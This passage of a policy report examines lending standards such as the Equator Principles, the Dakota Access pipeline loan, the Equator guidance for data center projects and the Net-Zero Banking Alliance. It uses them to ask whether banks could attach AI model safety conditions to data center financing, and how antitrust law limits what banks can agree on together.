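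The standard the project must meet depends on the country. In most poorer countries, it must meet the IFC's standards. In 35 "designated" countries, including the United States, it must at least comply with national law. These countries qualify because they are high-income members of the OECD, and the Equator banks do not themselves assess how good the laws are. Since 2020, a bank has also had to consider whether the IFC's standards could help it deal with a particular risk in a designated country.

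The client then writes a management plan for the risks it has found. If the project still falls short of the standard, the client and the bank agree on an action plan that lists the gaps and the steps to close them. The client must also consult the people affected, starting before construction. For riskier projects, it must set up a process for handling their complaints.

The IFC's standard also calls for the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples if a project would affect land they traditionally own or use, or would relocate them. The Principles define this consent as a process of negotiation aimed at agreement, and state that it gives no individual or group a veto. If it is unclear whether the client obtained consent, the bank decides whether the project may still go ahead.

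An independent consultant, acceptable to the bank and not directly tied to the client, reviews all of this for Category A projects. The bank may lend only if the project meets the requirements or the bank can justify an exception. Because each bank makes its own decision after receiving the consultant's advice, two Equator banks could disagree about the same project.

The findings then become contract terms. The client promises to obey environmental and social laws, carry out its plans, report at least once a year and, where relevant, dismantle the site properly at the end. White & Case's *Project Finance, human rights and climate change* explains that the Principles are voluntary for banks but become legally binding when loan agreements include them. An outside expert monitors the riskier projects, or checks the client's own monitoring, for the life of the loan.

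The client must put at least a summary of the impact assessment online. The bank reports each year how many deals it has closed, by category, industry and region. It names a project it has financed only if the client agrees.

### What a bank must do about a breach

If a client breaks one of these promises, the bank must work with it to fix the breach. If the client still hasn't complied by the end of an agreed grace period, the bank "reserves the right" to use its contractual remedies, including declaring an event of default.

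Suppose a mining company promised to compensate 200 families before moving them and then moved them without paying. An Equator bank would have to press the company for a plan and a deadline. If the company missed the deadline, the bank could declare a default or give it more time. The Principles would not require the bank to stop paying out the loan. In a syndicated loan, the bank would usually need other lenders' votes to demand repayment.

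The families could not enforce the Principles themselves, because the text creates no rights for anyone outside the contract. Outside checks on the banks are also limited. The Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting* says the office that administers the Principles does not verify members' reports or how members apply the rules. Full members must have a sample of their deals independently reviewed at least every three years, according to the Equator Principles website.

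### Whether the standard changed lending

Early research found differences between banks that adopted the Principles and other banks, but could not show whether the Principles caused them. *Banking on the equator* (2007) found that adopters were larger than other banks and had different social and environmental policies. Their shareholders did not react badly when they joined. The study concluded that banks adopted the Principles to signal responsible conduct.

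Amiram and colleagues studied 17,643 loans to US companies from 2001 to 2007. Citi, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan adopted the Principles at different times between 2003 and 2006. For each of these four banks, the researchers measured how loan terms changed after adoption and subtracted the change over the same period at banks that adopted the Principles later or never.

In a smaller set of 1,340 loans with usable contracts, adoption of the Equator Principles raised the chance of at least one environmental covenant by about 19 percentage points. The environmental wording grew by about 164 words, compared with an average length of 256 words. The covenants required borrowers to disclose problems, accept audits or clean up pollution.

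Interest rates at the adopting banks also fell by about 0.45 percentage points relative to other banks, which would save borrowers $1.4 million a year on the average loan of $302 million. Some of this drop may reflect cleaner companies choosing the adopting banks. In a comparison of the same borrowers over time, the reduction shrank to about 0.2 points and was only weakly significant.

The study also takes later renegotiations and early terminations as evidence that banks enforced the covenants. After adoption, loans with environmental covenants were 39 percentage points more likely to be renegotiated and 24 points more likely to end early. Those estimates exceed the sample's average rates of 33% and 12%, so they look too high to take literally. Companies also renegotiate loans for many reasons, and the study does not trace individual cases to an environmental breach.

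Borrowers' scores for reducing emissions improved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The scores come from a data company and rate commitment as well as results, so they are not measurements of pollution. They were available for only 3,042 loans. The study also covers general corporate loans, to which banks voluntarily applied the Principles' methods, and provides little evidence about dams or pipelines.

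For project loans, *Does it pay to be Green* (Power and Tandja-M., 2025) also found lower interest rates and more lenders per loan at Equator banks. But its model predicts that companies would not get the lower rates if regulation pushed them toward these banks. Part of the discount may therefore go to companies that were already safer borrowers.

These results weaken the objection that borrowers will always respond to an AI safety condition by demanding a lower rate or going elsewhere. Environmental terms and cheaper loans appeared together. But the banks had financial reasons for the environmental terms. Amiram and colleagues point out that cleanup claims can rank ahead of a bank's loan, and that US law can make lenders liable for contamination. A bank would have less to gain financially from asking about model testing.

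There is much less evidence about the projects themselves. As of 2019, Contreras and colleagues knew of no study showing whether the Principles had advanced sustainable development. The nearest evidence comes from development banks, which apply similar safeguards. Ray (2018) examined infrastructure projects since 2000 in the Amazon regions of Colombia, Ecuador, Peru and Bolivia. Projects caused less deforestation where safeguards required consultation with communities beforehand, while formal complaints procedures had no significant effect. This suggests requirements met before construction reduce harm more than procedures for dealing with it afterward, at least for forests.

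### BankTrack's criticisms and the association's replies

BankTrack, a group that monitors banks, has followed the Principles since they began. In 2020 it looked for evidence of consultation and complaints procedures at 37 Equator projects in high-risk industries such as oil, mining and hydropower. It could not find evidence of one or both at 24 of them, including 16 where it found neither, according to BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026).

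The figures show that outsiders often cannot check whether a consultation took place. They do not prove that 24 clients broke the rules, because a company may have run a consultation that left no public trace. BankTrack then studied nine projects more closely, and the affected communities reported unsatisfactory consultation and no effective way to get redress.

It also complains that member banks often leave out project names because clients refuse consent. In 2019, 79 organizations called for a central body to hear complaints about how banks apply the Principles. The Equator Principles Association, which then ran the standard, agreed to consider the idea, but its chair later said there would be no such body.

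The association conceded more on disclosure. In 2021 it published a database of projects financed since 2020, which BankTrack welcomed, and in 2022 it issued guidance on complaints procedures. It also promised to start reviewing the rules in 2024 but has published no timetable. The association dissolved as a legal entity in 2024, though the member banks kept the standard and an office to administer it.

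### The four US banks that left

Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024) reported in *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles* that all four banks Amiram and colleagues studied had left by March 5, 2024. Wells Fargo and Citi, a founding member, cited a restructuring of the Equator Principles organization. JPMorgan said its own experts and procedures made membership unnecessary, and Bank of America stressed its freedom to make its own decisions about risk. All four said the Principles would continue to inform their work.

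The reorganization may be a genuine reason for the exits. Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* also dates them to just after changes in governance and membership rules. But Republican politicians had been suggesting that banks could break antitrust law by joining environmental groups, and the banks' climate alliance had faced the same pressure. None of the four banks cited this pressure as its reason for leaving. The Equator Principles website now says that members must decide on loan terms independently and must not propose a collective boycott of any client, industry or project.

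None of the four appears to have returned. The Principles had 126 members in mid-2026, and BankTrack's July 2026 account mentions no returning bank. The latest change it records is another departure, by the Nordic bank Nordea in April 2026.

These exits matter for AI because JPMorgan helped lead two of the AI financings described earlier, and Wells Fargo and Citi also lend to the industry. The banks may still run similar checks, but they no longer have to refuse projects that fail or report publicly on how they apply the Principles. Wells Fargo said it would consider the Principles where it thought this appropriate.

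Even after the departures, an Equator bank that joins a group led by JPMorgan must apply the Principles to its own lending. A lead bank that hopes to sell part of a construction loan to Equator banks therefore has a commercial reason to prepare the assessments and covenants they need. That reason weakens if enough buyers are outside the Principles, as private credit funds often are.

### The Dakota Access loan

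The Dakota Access Pipeline carries crude oil 1,174 miles from North Dakota to Illinois. It passes under Lake Oahe, a Missouri River reservoir near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. The lake is the tribe's only source of drinking water, according to *A decade on, Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sues to shut down Dakota* (Mindock, 2026).

On August 2, 2016, 17 banks signed a $2.5 billion loan for the pipeline and a connecting line, according to BankTrack. Citi, TD Bank and two Japanese banks, Mizuho and the bank now called MUFG, led the group. The loan was for three years, according to AidData, a research group that tracks development finance. The main sponsors were Energy Transfer Partners and Sunoco Logistics.

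The project had passed an Equator Principles review. Citi (2017) rated it Category A, the highest risk category, and read the environmental assessment. A consultant confirmed that the permits complied with US law. ING (2017), a Dutch bank in the lending group, described similar checks and noted that the government had issued all necessary permits.

Under the version of the Principles then in force, the United States was a designated country, so a project there could largely meet the standard on consultation by obeying US law. But the tribe's main objection was to the way the government had consulted it, and the banks had only checked compliance with that same process.

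Opposition grew quickly after the loan closed, and thousands of protesters gathered near the river crossing. On September 9 a federal judge refused the tribe's request to halt construction, finding that tribal officials had repeatedly ignored the government's attempts to consult them, according to The Washington Times (2017). The Army began reviewing the crossing the same day. In November it decided that more discussion was needed, citing the tribe's history of losing land and the importance of the lake, according to the Interior Department's *Statement Regarding the Dakota Access Pipeline* (2016).

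### The banks' review and the sales

Campaigners asked the banks to cancel the loan. Citi (2016) replied that it had signed a contract and could not end it alone. It had spent four months pressing the sponsors to use security staff carefully and talk to the tribe. The lenders had also hired the law firm Foley Hoag to review the permits and the sponsors' policies on security, human rights and community relations. The sponsors agreed only to "review and consider" Foley Hoag's recommendations.

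The review came too late to affect the route. In February 2017, under a new administration, the Army Corps of Engineers granted the easement, or right of way, to drill under the lake. A month later Citi said the review was still under way and that rerouting the pipeline no longer seemed feasible. The review's public version compared US practice with international good practice, using the pipeline as a case study. JD Supra's *Public Summary of Foley Hoag LLP Report*, a legal commentary on the public version, concluded that companies can no longer expect legal compliance alone to win public acceptance. First Peoples Worldwide (2017), an Indigenous-rights group that had urged opponents to give the review a chance, said many of them had expected a whitewash from the start.

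ING, which held $120 million of the loan (4.8%), took a different course. It sold about $220 million of shares in the parent companies, stopped doing new business with them and met the tribe in February 2017. It offered either to keep pressing the sponsors or to sell its part of the loan. The tribe preferred a sale because the lenders had little influence left and a sale would send a message. ING announced the sale on March 21.

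ING gave up its place among the lenders, but under the sale agreement it kept some of the risk that the borrower would not pay. This was roughly the reverse of the risk transfers that banks sought for Oracle's data centers.

DNB of Norway and BNP Paribas of France also sold their shares of the loan, according to BankTrack. BankTrack lists ABN AMRO, BayernLB and Nordea as having announced sales too, although Nordea is not on AidData's list of lenders. If all 17 banks had held equal amounts, the three confirmed sellers would have held about 18% of the loan. In each sale, the buyer paid the bank for its share, so the pipeline lost no funding.

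The pipeline carried about 500,000 barrels a day from 2018 until oil prices fell in 2020, according to *Money Talks, Banks are Talking*. In 2026 it received final approvals that nearly doubled its permitted flow. On October 9 the tribe sued again to shut it down, naming the Army Corps, the federal pipeline safety agency and three officials as defendants, but not the lenders, according to KFGO's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe files lawsuit to shut down Dakota Access Pipeline* (2026).

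### How the dispute changed the rules

The dispute had more effect on the Principles than on the pipeline. In May 2017 ten Equator banks wrote to the association asking for significant improvements "to avoid similar situations in the future". Five of the ten were lenders on the Dakota Access loan when they signed, according to BankTrack, but none of the four lead banks signed. The association had announced a working group on high-income countries four days before the letter's date. BankTrack and Indigenous organizations also campaigned for tougher rules that year.

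The 2020 version removed the wording that treated projects in designated countries as compliant if they met national law. Milbank told its clients in *The New Equator Principles* (2020) that a US project could now face additional requirements, including the IFC's standards. If a project in any country has certain serious effects on Indigenous peoples, the bank must now have a qualified consultant compare the consultation with those peoples against both national law and the IFC's standard.

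If that rule had applied in 2016, and the banks had accepted that the crossing affected land or water the tribe traditionally used, much of the Foley Hoag review would have happened before the loan instead of after it. The banks would have learned about the gap while they could still refuse to lend. But they could also have accepted the gap as a justified exception, which is why BankTrack thinks the new rules are unlikely to keep Equator banks out of another project like Dakota Access.

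An AI safety standard that deferred to national law would have the same weakness. In a country with few binding rules on frontier models, a developer could pass the lenders' review just by following those rules.

### Could the lenders have stopped the pipeline?

ING said that it could not stop the project and never could have. Citi said that it had limited leverage once the deal had closed. Both banks had an interest in saying so, since a bank that could have stopped the pipeline would have had to explain why it didn't. But the claim is sound for a single lender, since ING had already committed its share of the loan.

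The claim is too strong for the group as a whole. By November 10, 2016, three months after signing, the sponsors had drawn only $1.1 billion of the $2.5 billion loan. The lenders still held the other $1.4 billion, or 56%, and the contract barred the sponsors from drawing it until they had the easement, according to Oil and Gas Investor.

That reason depended entirely on the government, and it no longer applied once the Army Corps granted the easement. The Rainforest Action Network's *RAN Statement on Final Loan Disbursements for Dakota Access Pipeline* then called on the banks to treat the last payment as a test of their commitments to Indigenous rights. No public account mentions another unmet condition that the banks could have used to withhold the money, and the sponsors expected access to it within days.

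The banks might have obtained such a condition if they had asked for it before August. The loan agreement could have made the final $1.4 billion depend on a consultant's finding that the consultation met the IFC's standard. Without that finding, the lenders could have refused to pay in February without breaching the contract, whether or not the easement had been granted, provided that enough of them voted against waiving the condition.

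Even so, a refusal would probably have delayed the pipeline rather than ended it. In November the company was already moving drilling equipment to the lake without the easement or the money. In February it expected to complete about $2.6 billion of debt and equity deals, including the $1.4 billion, so it was raising some $1.2 billion elsewhere. Some of that may have been for other uses, but the sponsors had more than one source of funds. Most of the pipeline was already built, so another lender would also have had a nearly finished asset as security.

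All 17 banks agreed to lend at the outset and the sponsors never had to look for replacements, so we don't know what would have happened if the banks had refused. The loan's three-year term gave lenders another chance to refuse in 2019, but by then the pipeline was earning money, and the current Principles would not cover the refinancing of a completed project.

The easement condition worked because it depended on a document from an outside party. Bankers did not have to judge whether the sponsors had behaved well enough, and the sponsors could not argue that they had nearly complied. An AI lender could similarly require an outside body to confirm that a developer had completed a safety test before the developer could draw funds. The lender would then depend on that body's independence. At Lake Oahe, the government withheld its approval in December and granted it two months later, after a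 change of president.

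## The Equator Principles guidance on data centers

The Equator Principles apply to every industry, so banks have had to work out for themselves what the rules mean for a data center. *Guidance to Support Effective Application of the Equator Principles for Data Centre Projects* (Equator Principles, 2026) offers them some help. The engineering firm Arup wrote the 41-page document, which came out in May 2026.

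The guidance "does not establish new principles or requirements", so a bank can ignore one of Arup's recommendations and still comply, as long as it follows the Principles themselves. Banks enforce the Principles through their loan agreements. The standard terms of the French bank Societe Generale include environmental conditions on draws, and the bank may withdraw its financing if a borrower materially departs from them, according to its *Equator Principles Implementation Report 2025*.

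### What lenders should examine

Arup treats a data center as a large industrial building that puts heavy demands on its surroundings.

| Subject | What lenders should look at |
|---|---|
| Energy | How much power goes to cooling and other overheads, the type of backup generation, how closely renewable supply matches use |
| Emissions | The carbon inventory, leaks of refrigerant gases, plans to cut emissions |
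| Water | Whether the cooling system evaporates water, local scarcity, wastewater |
| Waste | Discarded servers and batteries, possible uses for waste heat |
| Communities | Noise, air pollution, pressure on local utilities, public opposition |
| Supply chain | Working conditions and the sourcing of minerals for servers |

Because much of the harm may occur outside the site, lenders should also examine "associated facilities". These are facilities that the project doesn't pay for but needs in order to operate, and that nobody would have built or expanded without it. A gas plant that a utility builds to serve one campus could qualify. Without this rule, a bank could approve a fairly clean data center and overlook the power plant that causes most of the pollution.

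The Equator Principles guidance mentions AI mainly as a reason data centers need more power and cooling. None of Arup's suggested questions for lenders is about how a tenant develops, tests, secures or oversees an AI model.

### A one-gigawatt campus

Arup's largest worked example is a campus of ten buildings with about 1 gigawatt of computing capacity, on at least 300,000 square meters of undeveloped land. The campus is in a dry region next to small communities, and its cooling system uses a lot of water. It will rely on gas plants built by a local utility until the third year, when a new renewable energy farm will start supplying most of its power. It also needs a new substation and about 10 kilometers of overhead power line.

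The borrower will lease the buildings to a technology company. Construction has already begun, but nobody has consulted the neighbors. The borrower hasn't carried out a full environmental and social impact assessment, because national law doesn't require one.

The bank puts the project in Category A. The Principles normally accept this country's law as the standard, but the country's rules for data centers are still under review, and the bank decides they aren't enough. It therefore also applies the IFC's standards on risk assessment, pollution and resource use, and community health and safety. The banks that financed the Dakota Access pipeline had relied largely on US law before they signed.

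The borrower must now carry out the missing impact assessment. The bank examines the borrower's plans for water, consultation and complaints, and looks for ways to hold the tenant to account, such as audit rights, performance targets and reporting duties in the lease. Another plan should set out how the campus will coordinate with the owners of the gas plants, the power line and the renewable farm.

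The example is less demanding than it first appears. Arup lists displacement of residents and loss of habitat among the risks, but omits the IFC's standards on resettlement and biodiversity from those the bank applies. Construction has already begun, so the impact assessment can no longer change the choice of site. Arup gives no version of the example in which the bank refuses to lend. The rating does not depend on how the tenant plans to use the computers.

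### When the landlord doesn't control the computers

One risk in the example is the "Borrower's limited control over operations", which Arup elsewhere calls the "operational control" challenge. A landlord may have no direct control over the computing equipment in its buildings, although that equipment accounts for most of the project's value and much of its environmental impact. Where a tenant manages a risk, lenders should find out what arrangements govern the tenant's conduct and whether they work.

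Large amounts of carbon emissions can fall outside the landlord's responsibility. Suppose the campus needs another 200 megawatts for cooling and other equipment, and runs at full capacity on gas power for a year. It would use about 10.5 million megawatt-hours of electricity. An efficient gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so generating that electricity would produce 4.2 million tonnes, 42 times the Principles' threshold for extra climate analysis.

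But the tenant controls most of that electricity use. Under the usual accounting rules, the landlord would count the tenant's emissions as Scope 3, meaning indirect emissions from activities it doesn't control, and the Principles don't require borrowers to include these. Arup considers it good practice to look at them anyway, but a landlord could comply while leaving most of its campus's emissions out of its inventory.

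A landlord has even less control over a tenant's AI model than over its electricity use, which the landlord can at least meter. Arup's questions for lenders include whether contracts with tenants contain environmental and social duties, and whether those contracts provide for penalties and independent monitoring. These questions suggest that lenders can influence tenants through the lease, and lenders could impose AI safety conditions the same way.

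However, the tenant often has the stronger bargaining position. The Equator Principles guidance notes that when a developer builds a data center for one hyperscaler, the hyperscaler typically imposes strict environmental requirements on the developer, backed by reporting duties and audit rights. For a safety condition, the developer would have to impose requirements on the hyperscaler.

The problem largely disappears when the owner also runs the data center, because the borrower then controls its design, construction and operation. But hyperscalers that own their sites often don't need the kinds of loans that the Principles cover.

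### Influence before and after construction

Arup includes a chart in which lenders' influence over a project starts high at the concept stage and falls until operation. The chart is illustrative and not based on measurements. Early on, lenders can affect the choice of site, the cooling system, the standards that apply and the contracts. During construction, they can still improve management and reporting plans. Once the data center is operating, they mostly monitor it.

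The chart fits the risks from a building, since the choice of cooling system largely determines a site's water use for years. AI models change much faster. A tenant may train several generations of them during one loan, and nobody at the concept stage can know what the later ones will be able to do. Lenders therefore have the most influence before there is a model to test.

They could deal with this by agreeing on a process at the start, so that lenders wouldn't need to predict what new frontier models could do. For example, the lease could require the tenant to have an outside body test each new frontier model and report the results to lenders.

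### The passage on data use

Section 3.8.5 of the Equator Principles guidance, "Use of Data", is two paragraphs long and is the part closest to the subject of AI models. Arup warns that a data center may create risks to privacy and freedom of expression, for instance where a government can intercept data, restrict content or shut down networks. Arup also notes that operators "typically do not control the downstream use of digital services".

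Lenders should weigh these risks in light of local law, the borrower's clients and the site's intended uses. But Arup leaves the final judgment on "the intended purpose of the data centre" to each bank, based on its own lists of excluded or sensitive industries.

An exclusion list names activities that a bank won't finance, such as making certain weapons. It could help a bank reject a data center built for mass surveillance. But it would be a clumsy way to promote model safety, because a bank that excluded frontier AI altogether would lose the business and its influence over the developers. The risk also depends on how carefully a developer works, and a bank can't judge that from the industry alone.

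Separate lists also weaken the main advantage of a common standard. If one Equator bank refuses a project because of its purpose, the borrower can take it to another member with a shorter list.

### Could the Principles cover model safety?

A bank that wanted to ask about model safety could start with Arup's wording. If lenders should consider a site's intended uses when they assess privacy, they could also consider whether a tenant will use the site to train models that could help people carry out cyberattacks. The Principles already require clients to assess potential harm to human rights, and a dangerous model could threaten people's safety as well as their privacy.

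Guidance has widened the Principles before. They originally called on clients to identify the risks climate change posed to a project. According to BankTrack, which had campaigned for a broader approach, a guidance paper in May 2023 added the risks a project posed to the environment and society.

Banks have also made technical safety a term of a loan. In 2025 Société Générale and a pool of 12 commercial banks arranged a £5.5 billion loan for Sizewell C, a nuclear power station in England. Société Générale reports that the lenders appointed a nuclear safety consultant, who compared the project with the relevant standards and the lenders' own requirements. The loan agreement commits the borrower to a Nuclear Safety Action Plan that covers the gaps the consultant found, and independent consultants will keep monitoring it for the lenders.

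This is a good precedent for using outside experts, but a nuclear plant is an easier case. Its owner is responsible for the reactor, and lenders can draw on decades of nuclear regulation, while they have no equally settled standard for frontier models. A nuclear accident would also start at the financed site. A developer can train a model in one building and run it in another, so lenders would find it harder to link harm from a model to the data center they financed.

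The human rights duties have a similar limit. A bank can identify the people who live near a data center and require the borrower to consult them, but if the danger is that a model helps someone build a weapon, the people at risk could be anywhere. The duties are better suited to local or easily identified harms, such as a government using a data center to monitor its critics.

Guidance is also limited by what the Principles already require. The 2023 paper interpreted an existing climate assessment requirement more broadly, but the Principles have no requirement to assess AI models that Arup could have broadened in the same way. In its *Open Response to BankTrack and Colleagues* (2021), the Equator Principles association stressed that the Principles had always been a framework for environmental and social risks in projects, and still were.

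The current wording gives a bank good reason to ask who the tenant is, what it will use the site for and whether it has a safety policy, but there is no agreed standard for judging the answers. A firm duty would probably require changing the Principles or the IFC standards they are based on. The IFC is revising its standards, but it mainly finances companies in developing countries, so frontier models are unlikely to be a priority.

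### Which AI projects banks have assessed

Banks that follow the Equator Principles already assess many data centers. Data centers made up 20% (about 25) of the 126 projects MUFG assessed under the Principles in 2024, up from 15% the year before, according to its *Equator Principles Progress Report 2026* (2026).

The banks' reports for 2025 name some of the projects. The entries below come from three Equator Principles reports, *Mizuho Bank, Ltd. / AMOAI (2025)*, *Société Générale (2025)* and *MUFG Bank, Ltd (2025)*, and from a report by La Banque Postale, a French bank. The banks publish only totals for each risk category, but in three cases those totals narrow down the projects' ratings.

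| Bank | Examples of data centers named | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mizuho | Abilene Phases I and II, a campus in Atlanta | B or C |
| Société Générale | Project Jupiter, QTS Cedar Rapids | B or C |
| MUFG | Vantage OH1, AirTrunk in Singapore | Unclear |
| La Banque Postale | Projet Endeavour in France | B or C |

The Abilene project is probably the Texas campus that Oracle leases to supply OpenAI, although the reports don't name tenants. Mizuho had no infrastructure projects in Category A, so it must have given Abilene a lower rating. Project Jupiter has the same name as a site in New Mexico, and banks later offered that site's debt at a discount. Société Générale's only Category A project in the Americas was its one mining deal, a copper mine in Chile, so it didn't put Jupiter in Category A either.

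These ratings predate the guidance. Arup now advises banks to start by assuming that a data center could do significant harm, and to lower the rating only if the borrower supplies enough information to justify it. Arup lists undeveloped land, scarce water and new on-site fossil-fuel power plants among the typical signs of a Category A project. A bank that followed this advice might rate the next campus of this size more strictly.

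No entry in the lists is recognizably for the Texas and Wisconsin sites, although MUFG helped lead that loan. MUFG withheld the names of 25 project finance deals and listed many of the rest under code names. It also groups data centers with batteries and warehouses under "Others", so outsiders can't tell how it rated them. Standard Chartered's *Equator Principles Reporting 2025* gives totals but no project names.

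Several of the biggest lenders are not members of the Equator Principles. *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (Crosman, 2026) lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo and Bank of America among the main backers of data centers. Four of the six had left by March 2024, and the other two don't appear to be members.

The Principles also don't cover bonds or construction loans from private credit funds that haven't joined. They probably don't cover loans for chips either. Arup wants lenders to consider the minerals in servers, the carbon emitted in making them and their disposal, but the Principles may not apply to the loan that pays for the servers.

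### Responses from civil society

In June, Equator Principles (2026) said the guidance had received "strong positive feedback", without naming anyone who gave it. Campaigners have mostly criticized the data center boom rather than the guidance. Clements (2026) wrote *Engines of progress or machines of exploitation?* for the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which monitors companies' conduct. He argues that data center investment is opaque by design, and cites a report that Meta hid its identity from local officials in the Netherlands until negotiations over the country's largest data center had ended.

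Clements wants agreements to require early and continuous transparency because safeguards become much harder to strengthen after the parties sign, which fits Arup's chart of declining influence. The bank in Arup's example acts too late by that standard because it first looks for evidence of consultation when the campus is already under construction. Clements is concerned with pollution, water, land and the distribution of wealth, so meeting his demands would improve the data center's effects but wouldn't necessarily make the AI models safer.

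Lawsuits could give banks a stronger reason to follow the guidance. *Can banks financing AI data centres be held liable* (Thyagarajan, 2026) describes a legal study that found banks could face claims in India over the water and energy impacts of data centers they finance. Those claims could be based on a bank's own failure to assess the risks. A bank that had skipped Arup's checks might find it harder to defend itself, but the threat of such claims would give it little reason to ask about AI models.

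The UN Environment Programme Finance Initiative (UNEP FI), which works with banks and insurers, has since published broader guidance. Its *Data Centres and AI Services Sector Brief* (October 2026) is meant to help banks screen deals and talk to clients about AI services as well as data centers. UNEP FI says the brief's subjects include energy, water, human rights and jobs. A bank that used it could question an AI developer directly, which would avoid the problem that a landlord doesn't control its tenant's computers.

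## The Net-Zero Banking Alliance: why joint bank commitments failed

If one bank refuses to lend to an AI developer over safety concerns, the developer can borrow from another. Banks could make that harder by committing to a shared policy, as many did on climate change. In April 2021 UNEP FI, which later wrote the data center brief, brought 43 banks together in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Membership more than tripled, but many of the largest banks then left, and the alliance closed in October 2025.

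### What members promised

The founding banks came from 23 countries and had $28.5 trillion in assets, according to UNFCCC's *New Financial Alliance for Net Zero Emissions Launches* (2021). Each promised to align the emissions from its lending and investments with reaching net zero by 2050. At net zero, the world emits no more greenhouse gas than it removes.

According to UNEP FI's *43 banks launch Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, a bank had to set targets for 2030 and 2050 within 18 months of joining, starting with its most polluting sectors. Within 36 months, its targets had to cover all or most of nine sectors, including coal, oil and gas, and power generation. The bank also had to publish its emissions every year.

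A bank usually counts a client's emissions in proportion to its share of the client's funding. If an oil company with $10 billion of debt and equity emits 5 million tonnes a year, a bank that has lent it $1 billion counts 500,000 tonnes. The bank can reduce that figure by lending less or by persuading the company to emit less. The alliance preferred persuasion and did not require members to refuse any particular client.

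By July 2021 the alliance had 53 members, including MUFG. UNEP FI later counted 145 banks in 44 countries, with $74 trillion in assets, or 41% of the world's banking assets.

### How the alliance came apart

At first the rules became stricter. In 2024 members adopted new guidelines in a vote that required a turnout of more than half and the support of two-thirds of those voting (UNEP FI, 2024). The guidelines extended the commitment to underwriting, in which a bank helps a client sell bonds or shares (ESG Today, *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C*). Until then, a bank could help an oil company raise billions from bond investors without counting the emissions.

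JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley left the alliance between December 2024 and early January 2025. Five leading Canadian banks followed within weeks, according to Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*, and MUFG left in March. The six US banks are also among the main backers of AI data centers.

The remaining members voted in April to loosen the rules. Targets no longer had to align with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, only with "well below 2ºC, striving for 1.5ºC" (Leasing Life, *Net zero banks turn their back on crucial 1.5°C climate target*). The alliance's chair said the new rules reflected the slow pace of change in the real economy (Furness, 2025, *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*). Triodos, a Dutch bank that specializes in sustainable lending, left the day the alliance announced the result.

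The looser rules did not stop the departures. HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. On August 27 the alliance paused its activities and asked its members to vote on ending membership. It shut down on October 3, according to Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025). Its guidance remains public, and UNEP FI says it has helped almost 150 banks set more than 500 targets for particular sectors.

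### Did members lend differently?

A fall in members' lending to polluters would not prove that their promise had any effect. For example, if members cut this lending from $100 billion to $95 billion while other banks cut theirs from $20 billion to $19 billion, both groups' lending would have fallen by 5%, so the promise probably made no difference.

In *Business as Usual* (2024), Sastry, Verner and Marques Ibanez used official records of European loans to study banks with net-zero commitments. These banks neither reduced credit to the sectors they had targeted nor lent more to renewable energy projects. Their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or reduce their verified emissions. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects.

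In an earlier version of their study, covering bank lending in 19 European countries, Sastry and colleagues found that the largest banks and those most exposed to polluting industries were especially likely to make commitments. The lack of any effect is more disappointing because the banks that joined were those whose lending mattered most. But the study came out in 2024, six years before the first targets were due and too early to test the new rules on underwriting.

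*Walking the Talk?* (2025) reached a more favorable result using surveys of 644 bank executives and 4,719 companies in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives reported greener lending practices, and their borrowers were more likely to make green investments. These initiatives weren't limited to the alliance, and banks that were already greener may have been more willing to sign. A bank can also finance more green projects without lending less to polluters.

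Later in October 2025, researchers at the London School of Economics reported that banks had made little progress on climate change or had weakened their policies. According to TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025), 61% of the banks they assessed had no policy to encourage high-emitting clients to change, and none had committed to end all financing for new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity.

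### Why the alliance failed

Some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock and two other asset managers, accusing them of conspiring to reduce coal production. Donald Trump had won the presidential election that month after promising to expand oil drilling, and the six US banks left within about two months of his victory. The timing makes political and legal pressure the most convincing explanation for the first departures.

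BankTrack puts more blame on the alliance's design. Aubineau (2025) argues in *The NZBA has chosen the wrong side of history* that the coalition was never up to its task. He also criticizes the April 2025 vote, which ended the requirement that members follow the guidelines or explain why they hadn't. Weak rules help explain why lending didn't change, but not why banks left, since weak rules are easy to follow.

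The two explanations are compatible. Banks seem to have lost little business by being members, but they also had little reason to stay once membership carried a legal and political risk. The 2024 rules may have made membership more expensive, because large banks earn fees from underwriting oil companies' bonds.

Competition from outside lenders would have been a problem if members had refused profitable clients. Even near the alliance's peak, banks outside it held 59% of the world's banking assets, and an oil company could also turn to bond investors or private credit. But the European study found no cut in lending by committed banks, so the alliance never really tested how easily borrowers could replace its members.

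### What competing banks may agree on

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If several banks promise each other not to lend to a company, a court could treat the promise as a group boycott. Courts are especially likely to rule a boycott illegal when its members control something the target needs to compete, as the main AI lenders might.

Banks could not defend a boycott just by showing that it made AI safer. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional engineering society's rule against competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Court held that a group could not justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

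The risk depends on what the banks agree on.

| What the banks do | Example | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| One bank sets its own policy | It asks every frontier developer for outside safety tests | Low |
| The lenders on one loan agree on its terms | Twenty banks put a testing duty in a single loan agreement | Usually low, if they agree on nothing beyond that loan |
| Banks share a due-diligence standard | They ask the same questions, and each decides for itself whether to lend | Moderate, lower if the standard is voluntary and open |
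| Banks agree on whom to refuse | No member lends to a developer that fails the tests | High |

A common due-diligence standard, like the Equator Principles, leaves the final decision to each bank, so it is easier to defend in court than a joint refusal but less effective. The standard would still save each bank the cost of designing its own tests, and no bank could win business by asking fewer questions.

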